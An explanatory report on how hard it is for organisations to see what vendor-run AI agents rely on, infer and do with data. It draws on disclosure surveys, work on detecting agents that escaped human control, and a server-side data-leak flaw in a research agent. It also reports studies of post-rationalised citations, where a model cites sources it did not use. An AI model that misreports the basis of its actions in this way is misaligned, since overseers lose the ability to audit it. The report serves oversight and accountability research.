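# Opacity of third-party AI agents: what they rely on, what they infer and how they use data

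## What is a third-party AI agent, and who runs which part of it?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps, choosing many of those steps itself and acting in other computer systems. A third-party agent is one that an outside company, the vendor, built and operates. The organisation that uses it, the buyer, controls only the agent's settings and the access it gives the agent. Businesses and public bodies use such agents to deal with customers, support sales staff and handle routine IT and personnel requests. Most of the agent runs on other companies' computers, but the buyer is responsible for the result. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, holds organisations responsible for the data protection compliance of any agent they build, deploy or integrate into their systems.

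The word "agent" has no settled meaning. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists common features of agents, which plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user sets. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, defines an agent more loosely as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user.

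*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a catalogue of 30 products, uses a stricter test. To be included, a product had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions, change its surroundings as well as describe them, and handle vague requests across a range of tasks. The last condition excluded products that do one job, such as legal analysis, though these can meet all the other conditions.

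An agent differs from a chatbot mainly in that it can act. Asked about a late delivery, a chatbot drafts an apology for somebody to send, while an agent with the right access can send the apology, rebook the delivery and change the customer's record. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, which people often confuse. The action-space is what the agent can access, and whether it can only read it or also change it. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach its goal. For example, an agent might have permission to pay invoices but still have to follow a fixed procedure and wait for a signature. According to IMDA, most agents used in business are hybrids of this kind, which combine fixed rules with discretion.

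Many third-party agents are embedded agents, which the vendor delivers as a feature of a larger software product the client already uses, such as a customer records system. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Signals in the Noise* that the client organisation did not build the agent and can set its reach only as far as the vendor's set-up process permits. The same installation may serve hundreds of clients at once.

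HubSpot, which sells customer-records software, has agents called Breeze, for example. Users fill in fields in ready-made templates, and the product automatically picks the model, always one of OpenAI's. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product of the platform and the business that configures it.

The usual legal word for the buyer is "deployer", but sources use it differently. IMDA uses it for the organisation that puts the agent to work, while Bollinger and colleagues say the vendor is the deployer when the agent is embedded. The terms "buyer" and "vendor" avoid this ambiguity.

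### The parts and their operators

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The company that made the model, or a cloud company, usually runs it, and the vendor pays for each use, known as a model call. Engineers also call this "inference", but that word is better kept for conclusions that software draws about a person or company from data. Staufer and colleagues catalogued 30 products at the end of 2025. Only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models. Most of the other products depended on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Nine of the 30, all aimed at businesses, let the user choose between providers.

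A model on its own does nothing but answer. The orchestration layer, which the Frontier Model Forum calls the harness, turns it into an agent, and the vendor runs it. Suppose a request arrives:

1. The orchestration layer assembles a prompt from the vendor's standing instructions, the buyer's settings, the request itself and a list of available tools.
2. It sends the prompt to the model.
3. The model's reply either completes the task or names a tool and the inputs for it, for instance a search for a certain order number.
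4. The orchestration layer runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again.

The loop continues until the task is done or a step needs a person's approval. A new e-mail or a change in a database can start the loop without a person. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in its guidance for government bodies, also counts delegating tasks to other agents and retrieving memory as orchestration.

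Memory is what the agent keeps between steps and between sessions. Bollinger and colleagues describe two tiers, working memory and long-term storage. Working memory holds the current exchange, which moves to long-term storage when the session closes. The vendor usually holds both. Retrieval is the search for documents, records or web pages to give the model. Grounding means supplying the model with this material so that it bases its answer or action on it. The vendor normally runs the search, but the material may belong to the buyer or come from a website that neither company controls.

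A connector lets the agent read from or write to another system. The vendor or a separate tooling company may supply the connector, but the system it connects to often belongs to yet another party. Some agents instead operate a web browser or a whole desktop by clicking and typing, so they can do almost anything a person could do at that screen.

Two open standards increasingly govern these links. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to outside data sources and tools. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different makers find one another and hand over tasks, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) explains. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and Google launched A2A in April 2025. By the end of 2025, 20 of the 30 agents in the index supported MCP and six, all business platforms, supported A2A. The A2A figure is an early one,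 because the protocol's first stable version came out only in March 2026.

The difference between the two standards matters to a buyer because a tool on an MCP connection does a defined job when an agent calls it, while an agent on an A2A connection takes on a piece of work and decides how to do it. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), explains that the A2A protocol assumes this agent's tools, memory, model and plan stay hidden from the agent that requested the work.

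To use a connector, an agent needs credentials, usually an access token. The token lets software act in another system without a password, within a granted scope, until it expires or someone revokes it. The owner of the other system issues the token, someone at the buyer approves it, and the vendor stores and uses it. The token may keep working for months, even after the agent changes in ways the approver didn't anticipate.

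A tenant is one customer's separate area inside a vendor's shared service, so that two rival firms can use the same software without seeing each other's files. A sub-processor is another company to which the vendor passes the buyer's data, such as a model provider, hosting company or search company. Data protection law distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The ICO's list of the technology's new risks includes working out which of these roles each company in an agent's supply chain has.

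Three kinds of record can show what an agent did. A trace is the step-by-step record of one agent run, including its model calls, retrieved material and tool calls. An audit log is the record of events that the vendor makes available to the buyer, and it usually has much less detail than the trace. A resource-side log is the record kept by the system on which the agent acted, so it does not depend on what the agent reports.

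### Four ways in

The straightforward way to acquire an agent is to buy one deliberately. A department compares products, and the security, legal and purchasing staff review the choice before anyone signs. The quality of the review varies, but it happens because a new supplier and a new contract trigger it.

An update to existing software does not trigger a purchasing review. A vendor may pass its yearly security assessment and, some months later, add an agent to the product in a routine release. Joshua Marpet, hosting an SC Media webcast on the subject, observed that the customer's reviewers see only "a feature upgrade on the existing products", which have already passed. His guest came from Panorays, which sells software for monitoring suppliers and so has a commercial interest in this concern, but the problem is still easy to explain. Purchasing reviews are tied to suppliers and contracts,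 which have not changed here, so they miss the change in the software's behaviour.

Employees also bring in agents on their own, which security staff call shadow AI. A salesperson might sign up for an assistant to tidy their inbox, accept the terms and connect it to a work account. The service may be free, or cheap enough to claim as an expense, so no purchase order reaches the people who would have asked about it. If the firm's settings allow staff to make such connections, the salesperson has given an outside company a token that grants access to the firm's e-mail.

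The last route is the hardest to notice, because the new agent comes in through one that did pass review. Some agents can create sub-agents to handle parts of a task, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies. A sub-agent may run inside the same vendor's service, in which case little changes about who holds the data. But a purchased agent may also pass work to an agent that another company runs. Under A2A, it reads a published card describing what the other agent can do and delegates the task without a person arranging the handover. The buyer has no contract with that second company and may never have heard of it. A review before purchase could list the sub-agents known at the time, but the purchased agent may choose others later, in the middle of a task.

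### The distributor

In this invented example, a distributor sells kitchen equipment to hotels and restaurants. It has kept its customer records for years in one vendor's software. Last spring, an update added a sales agent to that software, and the sales director switched the agent on. To make it more useful, the distributor's IT administrator then gave it access to staff e-mail and to the finance system, which comes from a different vendor. The agent can issue credit notes in the finance system, which reduce what a customer owes.

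The combination is ordinary. The Australian Signals Directorate builds one of its own scenarios around a purchasing agent with access to financial systems, e-mail and contracts. In the distributor's case the parts fall to these companies:

| Part | What it is for the distributor | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A large language model, which the vendor uses call by call | The model provider, a sub-processor of the vendor |
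| Orchestration layer | The sales agent's own software, with the vendor's instructions and a few settings from the distributor | The customer-records vendor |
| Memory | Notes on past dealings with each customer, in the distributor's tenant | The customer-records vendor |
| Retrieval | A search across customer records, staff e-mail and the returns policy | The vendor runs the search; the e-mail provider holds the mail |
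| Connectors | One link to e-mail and one to the finance system | The vendor at the near end, the other platforms' owners at the far end |
| Credentials | An access token for each of those two systems | Each platform's owner issues one, the distributor approves it, the vendor holds it |

One morning a hotel e-mails its account manager to say that four of the ten dishwashers it ordered have arrived dented and that it wants money off. The e-mail triggers the agent, which retrieves the hotel's order history and some text about returns. The agent then calls a model, which infers that the hotel is likely to take its business elsewhere. By the time the account manager finds out at lunch, the agent has marked the customer "at risk" in the records, issued a credit note for £1,200 in the finance system and sent a friendly reply.

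She might reasonably ask why the amount was £1,200. IMDA names three things that are hard to establish about an outside company's agent, and all three make her question harder to answer. The first is what the agent relied on. The returns policy changed in January, but the old version is still attached to dozens of e-mails, so the agent may have based the credit note on either version or on neither. The second is what it inferred. Something in the hotel's message, or in two years of earlier ones, led to the "at risk" label, which may affect the next price the hotel gets. The third is what happens to the data. The e-mail thread, which included a colleague's remark about her sick leave, passed through the vendor to the model provider, and both may still have copies.

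The credit note adds a further problem because it exists in a system that neither the vendor nor the model provider runs. The finance software received it as a valid instruction with a valid token. The customer-records vendor and the finance company may each have tested their own product thoroughly without testing the two together on a case like the hotel with four dented dishwashers.

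## Why can a buyer see so little of what a vendor's agent does?

A record of what happened with the hotel's dishwashers probably exists, because agent software normally logs its steps. But the log is on the vendor's computers, where the distributor's account manager can't open it.

The buyer's problem is a lack of visibility, which is different from the better-known problem of explaining a model. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and explainability as whether anyone can understand why a system produced a particular output. Explainability is hard even for the company that trained the model, while visibility depends mostly on whose computers the agent runs on.

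### Three places to run an agent

Bollinger and colleagues asked what an outsider could detect of an agent that had escaped human control, so they had to work out which company holds which records. They found that this varies a lot by type of deployment.

In the first type, the buyer hosts the agent, running the orchestration layer on its own servers or in its own cloud account and paying a model provider for each call. The provider logs the model calls, and the buyer's systems log the tool calls. With standard logging software, the buyer can also keep a full trace of each run, including the model's inputs and outputs. If the distributor had built its sales agent this way, an IT administrator could look up the credit note and see which version of the returns policy the search had found.

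An embedded agent leaves much the same records, but the vendor has them. Even when the client can choose which cloud the product runs in, it gets only what Bollinger and colleagues call a "filtered view" of its own activity, through the vendor's reporting pages. It doesn't see the detailed records of the model calls or patterns across the vendor's other customers.

A hybrid agent keeps the orchestration, memory and tool calls on the buyer's hardware and uses an outside model only for reasoning. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can work this way. It runs on a programmer's own computer, can access the files there, and calls Anthropic's model for every step of reasoning. If it operates the screen, the screenshots and keystrokes stay on the client's side. The buyer can have the operating system record which files the agent opened and which programs it started, and that record survives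 even if the agent tampers with its own log.

In the hybrid case, the model provider sees only part of what the agent does. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which proposes a way to trace agents back to their owners, assumes that the provider hosts and logs the model but can't see into the machine where the rest of the agent runs.

| | Buyer-hosted | Hybrid | Embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where model calls run | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider, on the vendor's account |
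| Where tool calls start | Buyer's servers or cloud account | Buyer's own machines | Vendor's service |
| Who can keep the full trace | Buyer | Buyer | Vendor |
| What the buyer sees | Nearly everything except the inside of the model | The same, plus operating-system records | The vendor's reports and the results in the buyer's own systems |

For a buyer, the important distinction is between the last column and the others. The distinction between the first two columns is slight, since both kinds of agent usually call an outside model, and Bollinger and colleagues say that their types overlap. They also describe a fully local agent, which uses a downloaded model and involves no provider.

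### The buyer in the tool provider's seat

Drawing on Chan and colleagues, Bollinger and colleagues describe the embedded case as an inversion. In the earlier paper, the deployer operates the agent and serves it to users, and can generally see all of the agent's output. A company that provides one of the agent's tools sees only the part that concerns its own service. A flight-booking website, for example, sees the booking but not the rest of the trip the agent is planning.

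An organisation that hosts its own agent is in the deployer's position. With an embedded agent, the vendor is the deployer and the buyer is in a position like the booking website's. The buyer supplies data and access and sees what the agent did to the buyer's records but, unlike the booking website, is accountable for the agent's whole task.

The comparison slightly understates what the buyer can see. A booking website can look at only one service, while the distributor can check its customer records, e-mail and finance system. By comparing the times recorded in each, someone could establish in an afternoon that the agent changed the hotel's label, then issued the credit note, then sent the reply. They still couldn't tell what the agent had read beforehand or what the model had concluded from it.

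Buyers also can't see patterns across customers, and this gap is harder to make up for. Suppose the vendor rewrites the agent's standing instructions and the agent starts issuing credit a little too freely. The distributor sees one odd credit note and blames the dishwashers, whereas the vendor could see credit notes growing at hundreds of clients. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires job candidates. Any bias might become apparent only to someone looking across many companies that use such agents.

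A provider can detect patterns across accounts that a single customer can't see. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models. A single prompt could look harmless, but the pattern became clear when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. Anthropic was detecting abuse by its customers, but a vendor could use the same view across accounts to find faults in its own agent. The buyer has to rely on the vendor to look for those faults and report them.

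It is unclear how much the filtered view hides in practice. It could show only a monthly count of runs, or something close to a full trace. Bollinger and colleagues argue from the architecture, with support from earlier literature and expert interviews, and did not check vendors' reporting pages one by one.

Where an agent runs also limits what a buyer's security staff can catch. In September 2025 the security company Radware (2025) reported a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that let data leak directly from OpenAI's servers, so the business customer's own network held no record of it. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by then, and SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* reports that Radware confirmed the fix. Radware has a commercial interest in alarming people, but its point about records holds regardless, because a firm's network monitor can only log traffic that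 crosses the firm's network.

### A gap that hosting does not close

Many current models write out their reasoning at length before they answer or choose a tool. A buyer that wanted to know why the model settled on £1,200 would naturally look there, but the model provider may not release this text, even to a buyer that hosts its own agent.

*Thinking*, Anthropic's technical documentation for customers who call its models directly, explains that these customers never see the models' raw reasoning. They can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newest models they have to ask for it. They also receive the full reasoning in encrypted form, and they pay for all of it.

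The vendor of an embedded agent is the model provider's customer. If the agent uses one of these models, the vendor receives at most a summary of the model's reasoning, and the buyer receives only what the vendor passes on. A vendor that wanted to be completely open with the distributor could therefore share its prompts, search results and tool calls, but not the model's full reasoning, which it never received.

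### What vendors publish about their agents

The index by Staufer and colleagues gives the best count of what vendors disclose. They tried to fill in 45 fields for each of 30 agents, 1,350 in all, ranging from price and legal entity to outside testing. Seven of them filled in the fields using only public material such as documentation, websites, demos and published papers, and at least one other person reviewed each entry. They ran no experiments on the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the drafts, but only 23% responded and four offered substantive comments.

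The result describes the market as of 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues have since published it in the proceedings of a 2026 conference, and it still seems to be the latest edition.

They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or about one in six. The 1,350 include details no vendor would hide, such as the product's name and website. Gaps were more common in the eight of the 45 fields that concern safety: protective limits on the agent, isolation from other systems, the risks considered, internal safety evaluations, outside testing, benchmark results, schemes for reporting flaws, and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, 135 of these 240 safety fields were empty.

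Safety information was missing most often for agents made for businesses. Of the 104 safety fields for the 13 enterprise agents, 69 (66%) were empty, compared with 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat products. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23.

One reason is that vendors of business software tend to treat safety as compliance and data security, and publish certificates for those. The certificates are worth having, but a buyer can't learn how often the agent picks the wrong returns policy from a certificate that the vendor controls who can get into its servers.

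Other developers point to the safety documents for the underlying model, but these don't cover the agent either. Leon Staufer, the lead author, says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that critical behaviours come from the agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as the model. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the agents work at frontier levels of autonomy, but developers publish safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them.

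All this is information about a product in general. The account manager needs information about one run on one morning, and a vendor could publish no test results at all and still give its customers excellent logs. On this second kind of visibility Staufer and colleagues have less to report:

- Ten of the 30 agents gave users a detailed trace of their actions, with the model's reasoning visible.
- Six showed a summary of the reasoning without detailed records of tool use.
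- Twelve offered no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reached a limit.

For many of the enterprise agents studied, public information does not make clear whether a customer can monitor individual runs. A buyer comparing products would want to know this before signing.

### What the count leaves out

An empty field means that the researchers found no public information. Vendors may tell customers much more under a confidentiality agreement or behind a login, and a bank with a large contract can probably get test reports that a kitchen-equipment distributor can't. The figures are best read as a measure of what a buyer can learn before speaking to a salesperson.

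Staufer and colleagues concentrated on products with which customers build their own agents, rather than on ready-made agents inside larger products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. They recorded the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up. Their index is the best count available, but it mostly omits the agents that arrive in routine software updates, which get the least scrutiny. It therefore can't show whether those agents are any better documented than the rest.

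The figures are also nearly a year old, and newer evidence is thinner. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI assistants, 47.7% of survey respondents wanted more transparency about what the agent was doing. Of the 13 interviewees who gave a view, six did not consider agents transparent, three considered them partly transparent and four considered them transparent. Some would trust an agent despite the gaps if other safeguards gave them confidence. The study is at best indirect evidence about buyers, because it covers people who use assistants in their own work, not organisations buying a vendor's agent. It does suggest that even people who know software well still had this complaint as of October 2026.

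### HubSpot's agents and the vendor's blind side

The vendor can also lack a full view of its own agent. With HubSpot's Breeze agents, the platform and the customer each contribute part of the finished product, and Staufer and colleagues conclude that neither "fully controls or has visibility into the other's contribution".

HubSpot can't anticipate every business that will use its agent. It doesn't know, for instance, that one customer's staff have never taken the word "urgent" seriously. The customer knows its own business but can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. If the agent goes wrong, the cause may lie in how the model and the business interact, which neither party can see.

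By default, Breeze's actions need a person's approval, and most of what it can do is confined to the customer's internal databases and tools, which limits the damage outside. HubSpot also uses a protective layer around the model and had a security firm, PacketLabs, try to break in, but it publishes neither the method nor the results. When a change in the data triggers an agent, the agent can run in the background without approval, in which case the people who configured it have no routine occasion to notice what it does.

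Staufer and colleagues add that this mutual ignorance can lead to more robust solutions. This may be true if each side builds in protection against what it can't see. Their description of Breeze is less encouraging, because the platform concentrates on compliance and leaves agent-specific safeguards to the customer.

### Seeing an agent and stopping it

A buyer can have visibility without control, or control without visibility. The distributor might get a perfect log of the agent's work every evening but have no way to interrupt it during the day, or it might be able to stop the agent at any time without having the information to decide when to do so. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, respondents asked for both, but more of them wanted finer control over permissions and resources (56.1%) than wanted more transparency.

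Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four agents that can act on their own had no documented way: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. They may have a stop function that doesn't appear in public documents, but it is of limited use in an emergency if staff can't look it up.

On some enterprise platforms, the only choices are to stop every agent or to withdraw the agent from service. The distributor might therefore let the hotel's credit note through rather than hold up every other customer's order on a busy morning. That works in a disaster, but most managers would let the agent carry on with a doubtful £1,200 and sort it out later.

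An agent that starts work when an e-mail arrives can finish in seconds, before anyone knows it has started. Staufer and colleagues also found that two browser agents, from Browser Use and Perplexity, give the user no easy way to step in once a task is under way.

The buyer has even less control over whether the agent stays the same from one month to the next. The vendor can switch models, reword the agent's standing instructions or adjust its search without changing anything on the buyer's settings page. An agent that did well in the buyer's trial in March may be materially different by June under the same name. There seems to be no public count of how often vendors make such changes without notice, so it would be wrong to call the practice common, but the buyer is in a poor position to know whether it has happened.

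Changes made by a vendor's own suppliers can also affect the buyer indirectly. In 2026 Anthropic changed how some of its models handle reasoning carried over from earlier steps, so certain software built on them would return errors until its developers adjusted it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explained the change and pointed developers to guides for handling it. A provider should treat its customers this way, but a business using an embedded agent isn't the provider's customer and would hear about such a change only if the vendor told it.

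Documentation can disclose that something may change without giving the customer any control over the change. AWS's *Extended thinking*, which covers Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, warns that the instructions behind the reasoning summaries are "subject to change". Summaries from different months might therefore differ because the summariser got new instructions, even if the reasoning was the same.

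### Why vendors hold information back

Vendors and model providers have legitimate reasons to keep some of this information private, but those reasons do not justify everything vendors withhold. The strength of the reasons also depends on whether the information would go to the public, to one customer or to an auditor bound by confidentiality.

The vendor owes its other customers confidentiality, so it cannot show the distributor a trace from a rival's tenant. That is no reason to withhold the distributor's own trace, since the business data in it belongs to the distributor. The vendor could also report totals across customers, for example that complaints about credit notes doubled after a certain release, provided there are enough customers that nobody can identify one. If a buyer doubts the totals, an auditor could check the records behind them.

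A vendor's trade secrets are hard to separate from the buyer's data because every full trace contains the vendor's instructions. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide for developers using its openly available models, warns that the raw reasoning can contain harmful content or reveal rules from the instructions. It advises developers to study the reasoning themselves but not show it to end users. A business that embeds a vendor's agent is somewhere between a developer and an end user, because it didn't build the agent but is responsible for what the agent does. The vendor could black out its instructions and hand over the rest of the trace, including the search results and tool calls. It could also show the instructions to one trusted customer under a confidentiality agreement, but a vendor with hundreds of customers might reasonably prefer to show them to a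 single auditor.

Security is another reason to withhold details. A detailed account of an agent's defences, or a list of flaws the vendor hasn't yet fixed, could help an attacker. Staufer and colleagues answered this objection to their own work by reporting only what was already public. The risk is a good reason not to publish such details on a website. It is a weaker reason not to tell one customer, though every extra recipient adds some risk, and it is little reason not to tell an auditor. Many vendors accept this in practice. The developers of 18 of the 30 agents in the index ran programmes through which outsiders could report flaws, in some cases for a reward.

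The most serious objection to releasing a model's raw reasoning is that competitors could use it to copy the model. They can train a weaker model on the output of a stronger one, a process called distillation, and written-out reasoning is especially useful for this. Anthropic gives this as its reason for encrypting the reasoning. Restricting access to customers would not be enough, because the companies behind the 24,000 fraudulent accounts posed as customers.

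But a provider can know who a particular customer is. In 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* invited customers who needed the full reasoning of its Claude 4 models "in rare cases" to contact its sales team, and AWS referred its customers to their account teams for the same purpose. Neither page specified who qualified. The offer shows that a provider worried about copying could still consider disclosing the reasoning to a customer it had checked. An auditor examining a few runs on the provider's premises would pose even less risk.

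The copying argument also applies only to the model's output, so it gives a vendor no reason to conceal which model handled a request, when the instructions last changed or which documents the search returned. The distributor owns the two versions of the returns policy that may have led to the £1,200 credit note, and could read them without learning anything about how to build a model.

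## What information does the agent rely on when it answers or acts?

The sales agent based the £1,200 credit note on several sources. It searched the distributor's files, but its prompt also contained the vendor's instructions and notes on earlier dealings with the hotel, and the model drew on what it had learned in training. An agent's citations usually cover only the documents it retrieved, and even for those they are less reliable than they appear.

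### From 200,000 documents to two citations

Grounding starts before anyone asks a question. The vendor's software cuts the buyer's documents into passages and builds an index of them. The index records which words each passage contains and stores a vector, a long list of numbers, for each passage. Passages with similar meanings have vectors that are close together, so a search for "dented" can find a paragraph on "transit damage" even if the paragraph never uses the word "dented".

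Suppose the distributor has 200,000 documents and the agent searches with the account manager's permissions. When the hotel's e-mail arrives, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It excludes everything the account manager isn't allowed to open, which leaves 40,000 documents.
2. It turns the e-mail into a search query, for instance "damaged dishwasher returns credit".
3. It ranks the passages in those documents by how well they match the query and keeps the best 20.
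4. It puts five of the 20 into the prompt, because longer prompts cost more and irrelevant text can distract the model.
5. The model writes the reply and settles on an amount.
6. The model, or a separate program that runs after it, attaches citations to two of the five passages.

Many agents search more than once. In *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works*, Connell explains that the orchestration layer of Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, may search several sources repeatedly before it answers.

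The account manager sees two links, one to the hotel's order and one to the January returns policy. The prompt also contained three passages she doesn't see, including an old e-mail that quotes last year's policy. If the most useful paragraph in the archive had ranked sixth, the model would not have received it, and the reply would not have shown that it was missing.

If the hotel disputes the credit six months later, the distributor will need a good deal more than two links to work out how the agent arrived at it:

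| Stage | What remains | What the distributor sees | What it would need to repeat the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 200,000 documents | The documents as they are now | Each document as it stood that morning |
| Permission filter | 40,000 documents | Today's permissions | That morning's permissions |
| Query and ranking | 20 passages | Nothing | The exact query, the ranked list and the version of the ranking software |
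| Prompt | 5 passages | Nothing | The full prompt, including instructions and memory |
| Answer | One reply, one credit note | Both | The model version and its settings |
| Citations | 2 passages | Two links | The cited text itself, since a link may now open a newer version |

Even with everything in the last column, a second run might produce a different amount. Models normally pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Turning the randomness off doesn't fully solve the problem. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, turned it off for 100 prompts and compared commercial services' outputs with those from their own copies of the same two models. The outputs never matched exactly. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain that providers process many customers' requests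 together, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic.

It is therefore sensible to repeat the run many times. If 48 of 50 runs give £1,200, the recorded inputs probably account for the amount, but if the runs range from £400 to £2,000, the hotel's result was partly luck.

### Inputs without a citation

The vendor's standing instructions could explain the credit note as well as any returns policy. A line such as "settle small complaints quickly to protect the relationship" might matter more than all five passages. Chauvin and colleagues recount three incidents in 2025 in which changes to hidden instructions had effects visible to users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

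Memory is harder to check, because the agent may have written it. A note from last year that the hotel "expects generous treatment" could be a fair summary of a phone call or a misreading of one impatient e-mail. Either way, the agent may treat the note as a fact about the customer.

Tool outputs usually arrive as data fields. The finance system might return a unit price of £3,000 and an unpaid balance, and the agent might use both in a calculation without citing them. The distributor can look these values up later if the finance system keeps old values. Web pages are less dependable evidence because their owners can change them at any time.

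Training leaves the least evidence. The model has processed many returns policies, so it could produce a typical allowance for a dented appliance without using any of the distributor's documents. There is no file the account manager could open to check whether it did.

### Microsoft's account of Copilot

Microsoft publishes a fairly detailed description of the information Microsoft 365 Copilot is designed to use, but this is not evidence of how well the design works. *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* lists the sources as work data, the web, anything the user attaches and the model's general training. Work data includes e-mails, files, chats and meetings, plus accounts and sales opportunities from Microsoft's customer-records software.

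The information Copilot can use depends on the version, so customers need to know which one they have. With an add-on licence, Copilot can search a firm's internal material. Users of the similarly named Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat can't call up the organisation's files, e-mails or chats in a prompt, according to Microsoft's guidance on web access.

According to Microsoft's documentation of its index, Copilot retrieves only content the current user already has permission to open. This protects confidential information only as well as the firm's file-sharing settings do. If someone in personnel shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company, Copilot can retrieve it for any employee.

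The ranking depends on the user's own activity and close colleagues as well as the words of the query, so two employees with identical permissions may ask the same question and get answers based on different documents. Microsoft names these signals in its documentation but does not give their weights. Copilot also consults the index again after the model has responded. Microsoft calls this step post-processing but does not explain what it changes.

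Microsoft's list of supported content excludes shared mailboxes and archived mail, but a distributor whose complaints go to a shared address might reasonably assume that Copilot had searched them. Microsoft indexes changes to existing documents immediately, but it adds new files on shared sites only once a day, so a policy uploaded at nine may be missing from an answer at ten. Administrators can exclude particular sites or files but can't switch off the semantic index.

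Copilot's web searches are easier to inspect than its searches of a customer's own files. Copilot turns the user's prompt into a short query for Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Microsoft says that it doesn't send the full prompt unless the prompt is very short. Microsoft also announced that it would show users the exact queries and the sites searched, next to the citations. For Copilot Chat, it says that the customer's administrators can look up the logged prompts, queries and responses. In its account of the index, Microsoft mentions no such display for internal searches, which it says take place "behind the scenes".

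### What a citation proves

The account manager opens the January returns policy that the agent cited and finds that it allows 10% off the price of a damaged machine. For four dishwashers at £3,000 each, that comes to £1,200. Last year's policy, which was also in the prompt, gave a flat £300 for each damaged machine, which comes to the same total. The account manager therefore can't tell from the amount which policy the agent used.

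The citation is correct because the cited policy supports the amount. It may still be unfaithful, meaning that the model didn't use that policy to arrive at the amount. This distinction will matter when a £5,000 oven arrives dented, because the new policy allows £500 and the old one £300.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) drew this distinction and tested it on Cohere's Command R+ model. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved text.) The researchers took a statement for which the model had cited a source, added it to randomly chosen documents and ran the model again. It cited the random document in 116 of 936 cases, or 12%. They suspected that the model had chosen its answer first and then matched a passage to it, which they called post-rationalisation.

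Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with better controls. They gave a small open model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) a question and five passages, and told it to end every sentence with one citation. Then they copied four consecutive words from one of its sentences into a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence, and asked the question again with the original source still in the prompt.

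In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added four words to the plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode instead.

The citation moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, and for 2.9% on a fourth set with web passages. The second run would have been identical to the first without the added words, so those words must have caused the moves. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web passages. The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed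 a small improvement.

These figures shouldn't be applied to a current commercial agent, because the model is from 2024 and tiny by today's standards, and all the tests used one prompt. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the second passage did contain the words once they had added them, so a model that cited it was arguably following the instruction to answer from the passages. That is a fair objection to the word "unfaithful", but it does little to reassure a buyer, because on either reading the citation shows where certain words occur and may not show where the answer came from. The rate also isn't an upper limit, because the test detects only citations that move, and a citation that stays put can still be wrong about what the model used.

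Some evidence also comes from inside a model. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) altered internal signals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small open model, to find the parts that determine whether it adds a citation. Those parts relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same name appeared in the answer and the passage. Such matches are common in business files. In the distributor's archive, e-mails that quote either policy often have the same customer's name at the top.

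A more direct test of reliance is to remove a passage from the prompt and run the agent again. In the hotel's case, removing either policy alone might leave the amount at £1,200, because the other would still support it. The tester would therefore have to remove each in turn and then both. The vendor could do this quickly. The distributor doesn't control the prompt, so it can only hide documents from the search and hope that nothing else changes.

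### Which model answered

The reply to the hotel also depended on a particular model, which the distributor may be unable to name. Many products choose a model automatically. Copilot's default mode is "Auto", in which the system decides how long to reason, according to a Microsoft product notice (2025). Chris Menard Training's blog post *Microsoft 365 Copilot Model Picker Changed* reports that Microsoft now appears to hide the names of specific GPT models from many users.

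An agent sometimes relies on more than one model. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes how GPT drafts a report and Claude then reviews and strengthens it. This is the default when an administrator has enabled Anthropic's models. A reader who finds an error in such a report can't easily tell which model introduced it.

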